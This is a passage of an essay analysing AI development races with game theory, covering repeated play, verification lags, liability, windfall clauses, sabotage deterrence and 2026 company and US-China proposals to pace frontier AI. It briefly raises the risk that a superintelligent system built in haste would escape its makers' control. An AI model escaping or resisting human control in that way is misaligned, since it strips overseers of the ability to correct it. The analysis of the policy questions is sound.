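The careful newcomer has a better defense than the second gunman because it claims to lower the total risk from 20 to 17 percent. It resembles someone who joins a firing squad to take the place of a better shot. Parfit's example doesn't show that joining for this reason is wrong, and his reasoning about what people ought to do together is most useful when enough of the others are willing to do their part. But the defense works only if the newcomer actually makes the race safer, so a newcomer that claims only to make no difference can't use it.

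### When rivals reason alike

The argument that "someone else will do it anyway" assumes that the rival's choice is fixed. David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) suggests a reason to doubt this even when neither side can influence the other.

In Newcomb's problem, a player can take both a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box, or only the closed box. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it didn't. Because the money is already in place, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. But people who take only the closed box nearly always leave richer than those who take both.

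Under causal decision theory, the player should choose the act that would cause the best results, which is taking both boxes. Under evidential decision theory, the player should choose the act that would be the best news about the results, which is leaving the $1,000.

Lewis replaces the predictor with a second player. Each player may take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other does not take $1,000.

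| | Other leaves the $1,000 | Other takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take it | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the two people think alike, each one's choice is also evidence of what the other will do, as in Newcomb's problem. With these amounts, evidential decision theory recommends leaving the $1,000 if the probability that the two choices match is above 50.05 percent, so the resemblance can be very slight. Lewis sided with causal decision theory and would have taken the $1,000.

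In Conitzer's Prisoner's Dilemma, with r = 3/4 and damage that adds up, the required probability is higher. Let m be the probability that the rival makes the same choice as the actor. The expected payoff is −(3/4)(1 − m) for holding back and 1/4 − (3/4)m for racing, so holding back has the higher expected payoff if m is above 2/3. If m is 80 percent, the expected payoff is −0.15 for holding back and −0.35 for racing. Causal decision theory still recommends racing, because the actor gains 1/4 by racing whatever the rival does.

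The evidential argument works only if the actor's own choice changes what it should expect its rival to do. This is different from trusting the rival, which is never enough to justify cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

AI companies are alike in hiring from the same small group of researchers and worrying about the same competitors. But they have different owners, finances and beliefs about the danger, and a probability above two thirds is a demanding threshold. A company that already knows how it reasons may also learn little more about its rival from its own final decision. If it has seen the rival start a training run, its own restraint can't be evidence that the run never began.

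Two companies can still make the first premise true by believing it, like Conitzer's tenants with their candles. Neither needs evidential decision theory to escape this, because a pause the rival can see may change what the rival expects, and causal decision theory also counts that effect.

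## What could make mutual restraint hold?

Two racers may both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing and still fail to hold back. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, trust alone can't help them, and restraint can last only if something in the game changes, such as how often the racers interact, what they can see of each other, or what they gain by racing.

### Meeting again

In Conitzer's Prisoner's Dilemma, with r = 3/4 and damage that adds up, a player gets 0 if both hold back, 1/4 by racing alone and −1/2 if both race. Suppose that the players face this choice every year, and that each follows a "grim trigger": it holds back until the other races, and then races forever. A player that breaks the agreement gains 1/4 this year and loses 1/2 in every later year. If it values each year's payoff at δ times the previous year's, cheating doesn't pay when

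1/4 ≤ (1/2)(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3.

Mutual restraint can hold in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where δ is the weight a player gives next year's payoffs relative to this year's. T is the payoff for racing while the other player holds back, R is the payoff when both hold back, and P is the payoff when both race. A threshold of one third is easy to meet if the race is sure to continue, since most governments and companies value next year's results at far more than a third of this year's. But δ also depends on how likely the race is to last another year. A player that sees only a 30 percent chance of that has a δ of at most 0.3, however patient it is, and so falls below the threshold.

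A catastrophe that ends the game weakens the grim trigger, because nobody can punish a cheater afterward. Suppose a lone project has a 20 percent chance each year of ending the game and two projects have a 40 percent chance. The payoffs already include the expected damage, which is the same as before, so the only change is that the punishment may never come. The required δ rises from 0.33 to 0.45. If the chances are 40 and 80 percent, it rises to 0.71.

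Punishment also fails in the last round. A player that presses Conitzer's button, or makes the single deployment in Tan's model, has no reason to fear later retaliation. If both players know which round is the last, they will race in that round whatever happened before. That removes the reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Repeated play therefore restrains the many smaller steps, such as training runs and releases, better than it restrains the final decision.

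A binding conditional promise can make restraint hold even if the game is played only once. Suppose each player can sign a promise to hold back if and only if the other signs too. A player that signs gets 0 if the other also signs and −1/2 if it doesn't. A player that refuses gets −1/2 either way, so signing can only help.

AI companies have made looser promises of this kind. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence first. A Lawfare article quotes a market-leading company as saying it expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Neither promise binds the company in the way the example requires, because each company decides for itself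 whether the condition has been met.

A joint promise could also be illegal. Antitrust law restricts agreements in which competitors limit what they produce, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination* describes concern inside the laboratories that working together on safety would attract regulators' attention. The Lawfare article argues that a coordinated pause raises this problem most acutely.

### Seeing what the other side does

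The grim trigger calculation was based on a player noticing cheating within a year. If detection takes k years, the cheater collects 1/4 in each of them, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/3. δ must therefore be at least 0.58 if detection takes two years and 0.80 if it takes five.

Fudenberg and Koh study such a delay in their model of two firms that can change speed. A firm's new capabilities earn profits, create danger and become visible to the rival only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races builds a lead during the lag, and it keeps that lead even if the rival starts racing as soon as it finds out. Putting the earlier example (α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2, ρ = 3) into their formulas gives the longest lag at which two firms can still keep pace with safety research.

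| Constant hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None: pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

A shorter lag matters most at intermediate levels of danger. It makes pacing possible there but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual racing is an equilibrium at every lag in this version of the model.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by admitting outside evaluators who track their unreleased systems. This is also the first step in the plan Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to each leading company, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this on its own and in October agreed to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Mowshowitz praises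 the commitment, which OpenAI matched, but reports that neither company has given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

Cold War negotiators often left activities that were hard to monitor out of their agreements. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. It allowed underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes, because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how many inspections to permit. In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which ended in 1972, the two countries limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the warheads on each missile.

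Both agreements lasted, but both countries put more effort into what remained legal. They carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all underground, and they fitted several warheads to each missile. A limit on activity that rivals can see is useful only if the hidden activity is less dangerous or can't replace it. The 1963 treaty did reduce radioactive fallout, because underground tests release little of it.

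For AI, large data centers are the obvious thing to limit, since they use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Better algorithms are much easier to hide, and they could make a permitted amount of computing power more dangerous each year. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, in case the two governments ever want one.

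### Changing the prize and the penalty

In Tan's model, a state goes first if its expected prize, (1 − p)V, is larger than the cost of deployment, c, however large the shared loss D. A penalty that only the leader pays would change this. If the state that causes a catastrophe has to pay an additional ℓ, going first is better only if

(1 − p)V > c + pℓ.

Tan finds that a private liability of 2D eliminates the "suicide region", in which states deploy even though they expect to lose. With ℓ = 2D, the right-hand side equals the cost of deployment plus the expected loss to both states, so the leader deploys only if the two states together would gain. In the earlier example with a deployment cost of 8, a state went first for any prize above 10, but with this liability the prize would have to be above 510.

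His other remedy is to share the prize. If the leader gives the follower a share s, going first is better only if (1 − 2s)(1 − p)V > c. In the example, the follower's share would have to be just over 49 percent to close the suicide region, which would leave the states with almost no reason to care who wins.

Smaller transfers can help if one side is already ahead. In the example from *Racing to the Precipice*, team A led by 0.3, enmity was 0.5, and A gave up enough safety to leave a 40 percent chance of disaster. Suppose the teams had agreed that the winner would hand over 0.1 of its prize. A safe win would then be worth 0.9 and a safe loss 0.6, so B would have no reason to overtake if

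0.6s ≥ 0.9(s − 0.3), which means s ≤ 0.9.

The chance of disaster would fall to 10 percent. Even though A pays the transfer, its expected payoff would rise from 0.6 to 0.81.

A windfall clause is a promise by developers to give away a large part of any extremely high profits. Bova, Müller and Harack added one to this model and found that firms benefit from joining in a wide range of cases, and that they join more often when the race is more dangerous. It also matters who receives the money. If the 0.1 went to a cause that neither team valued, the winner's safety level would rise only from 0.6 to 0.675. The clause also depends on the winner honoring it, and a winner powerful enough to dominate everyone else could keep the prize.

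Liability has a similar weakness, since no court can collect damages after a catastrophe that destroys the courts. Tan accepts this but argues that the threat still deters developers, because they can't tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable, and the same flaws could cause a small disaster or a final one. But only the survivable cases add to the expected penalty. If courts would still function after only a quarter of possible catastrophes, the liability would have to be 8D instead of 2D, which no company could pay. A government could instead require insurance or a large deposit before deployment, or penalize unapproved deployments, but rival states have no common government that could do this.

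### Threatening to sabotage

An actor's threat to join the race is not credible if joining would leave it worse off. A threat to sabotage the rival's project avoids this problem, because sabotage would remove a danger instead of adding one. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy of this kind called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for sole control of superintelligence would first spy on the project, then secretly interfere with its training runs, and as a last resort attack its data centers. Since each side would expect this, neither would make such a bid.

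With r = 1/4, a player gains 3/4 by racing alone. If a ruined project costs it 1/2, the threat deters it when the chance m of successful sabotage satisfies

(1 − m)(3/4) − m(1/2) < 0, which means m > 60 percent.

The rival also has to be willing to carry out its threat of sabotage, so it has to see the danger that sabotage would remove as worse than the drawbacks of sabotage, including the risk of war.

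Critics doubt both conditions. The forecaster Peter Wildeford argued in 2025 that a state may not be able to see how close its rival is to superintelligence. Researchers at Rand objected that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas here a state would have to attack first, based on intelligence reports, and might start the war it wanted to avoid. A state that feared sabotage would also have reason to hide or bury its data centers, which would make any agreement harder to verify.

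Hendrycks and his coauthors recommend that states make their thresholds clear in advance and build data centers away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. These steps would reduce the risk of escalation, but they would not help much if the decisive advance came from a new algorithm running on ordinary-looking computers, or if sabotage delayed the project by only a few months.

### What the racers believe

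A state that takes the danger seriously may hold back without the penalties or threats that an indifferent state would need, as long as it knows that its rival takes the danger seriously too. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence should take the danger seriously.

Those reasons assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But a government that believes this and is losing the race has a strong reason to attack before its rival finishes, which could start a war between great powers. A system that could defeat another superpower would also be very hard for its makers to control, especially if they built it in a hurry. If they did control it, the few people in charge would have enough power to threaten democracy at home. Believing in a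 decisive advantage therefore makes racing look more dangerous as well as more rewarding, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma instead of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

In Conitzer's terms, they are arguing that r is above 1, so a state would not want to race even if its rival held back. This doesn't follow from the assumptions alone, because a more powerful system also brings a larger prize, which lowers r. A government confident that its engineers could keep control might accept both assumptions and still put r well below 1. The argument is more convincing against a government that admits it doesn't know how to control such a system but wants to build it first anyway.

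Even a government that agrees with Katzke and Futerman needs to expect its rival to agree before it holds back. The prospect of a decisive advantage makes holding back alone more dangerous, so restraint requires more trust. Joint testing could therefore help in a way that speeches can't, because each side would see the evidence that worries the other.

### What companies have proposed and done

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing automated AI research. They wanted governments to have the option of slowing down, but did not ask them to do so immediately.

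In his September essay, Amodei went further and said companies must improve their models more slowly. As a second step, he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law hinders such agreements. The third step was to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they would comply and others could verify their compliance. He thought even an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

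On November 30, Amodei set out five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the government could block models it considered unsafe, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing. For the speed limit, Amodei suggested that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors.

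Anthropic adopted a waiting period of only 14 days for itself, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. If each generation took 120 days to develop, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12 percent, compared with 50 to 75 percent for the period Amodei recommends. The real effect would be smaller because staff could keep working with older models during the wait. The gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the minimum of 60 that Amodei recommends is about what one would expect from a company that wants a rule for everyone but has to compete until one exists.

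Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it a better example of voluntary restraint than the pauses earlier in the year. However, six weeks is short, and the company had just raised money in a record stock market debut.

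A law like this would be hard to pass. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, notes that President Trump strongly opposes pacing and any binding regulation of AI. Overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats won at least 56 Senate seats and 250 House seats in November, so they would need many Republican votes. Wiblin expects more support for narrower measures, such as protecting models from theft and requiring companies to report incidents to Congress. Even without limiting the speed of AI development, both would make hidden activity easier to see or harder to exploit.

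Other politicians think that pacing is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

### What the United States and China have agreed

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

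Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for AI to remain under human control at all times, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state media report. Bessent said afterward that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Another meeting was due in Miami in December.

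An alert channel could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, the danger Schelling described with bombers and seagulls. Shared testing could bring the two governments' estimates of the risk closer. But neither country has publicly accepted a limit on how fast it develops AI, so there is not yet any restraint to verify or reward.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. Wiblin thinks strong export controls would improve America's position if it ever wanted a treaty. The controls could also convince China that the United States intends to win the race, which would make an American offer of mutual restraint harder to believe.

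### The case against coordination

An agreement among competitors to develop more slowly can look the same whether it protects the public or their profits. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among those who warn that government intervention could mainly benefit established firms. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and doesn't want the industry to regulate itself.

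Whether pacing protects the leader depends on its form. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leading firm slows down while the other develops at full speed until it catches up, so the leader gives up its advantage. A rule that slowed every firm equally would preserve that advantage, and one with high fixed costs could keep new firms out. Amodei wrote in September that coordination would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Keeping that advantage makes coordination easier for a leading company to accept, but it also gives smaller competitors reason to be suspicious. Having an independent body with no stake in any company set the pace would address part of their concern.

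The other fear is that democracies would restrain themselves and lose their lead. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, mainly by not making it easier for China to catch up. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be almost as bad as the catastrophe has good reason to reject a unilateral slowdown, and to demand very reliable verification before accepting a mutual one. But this is an objection to an agreement China could secretly break. It is much weaker if both sides can observe the limit and the United States has a large enough lead to resume development before a violation becomes decisive.
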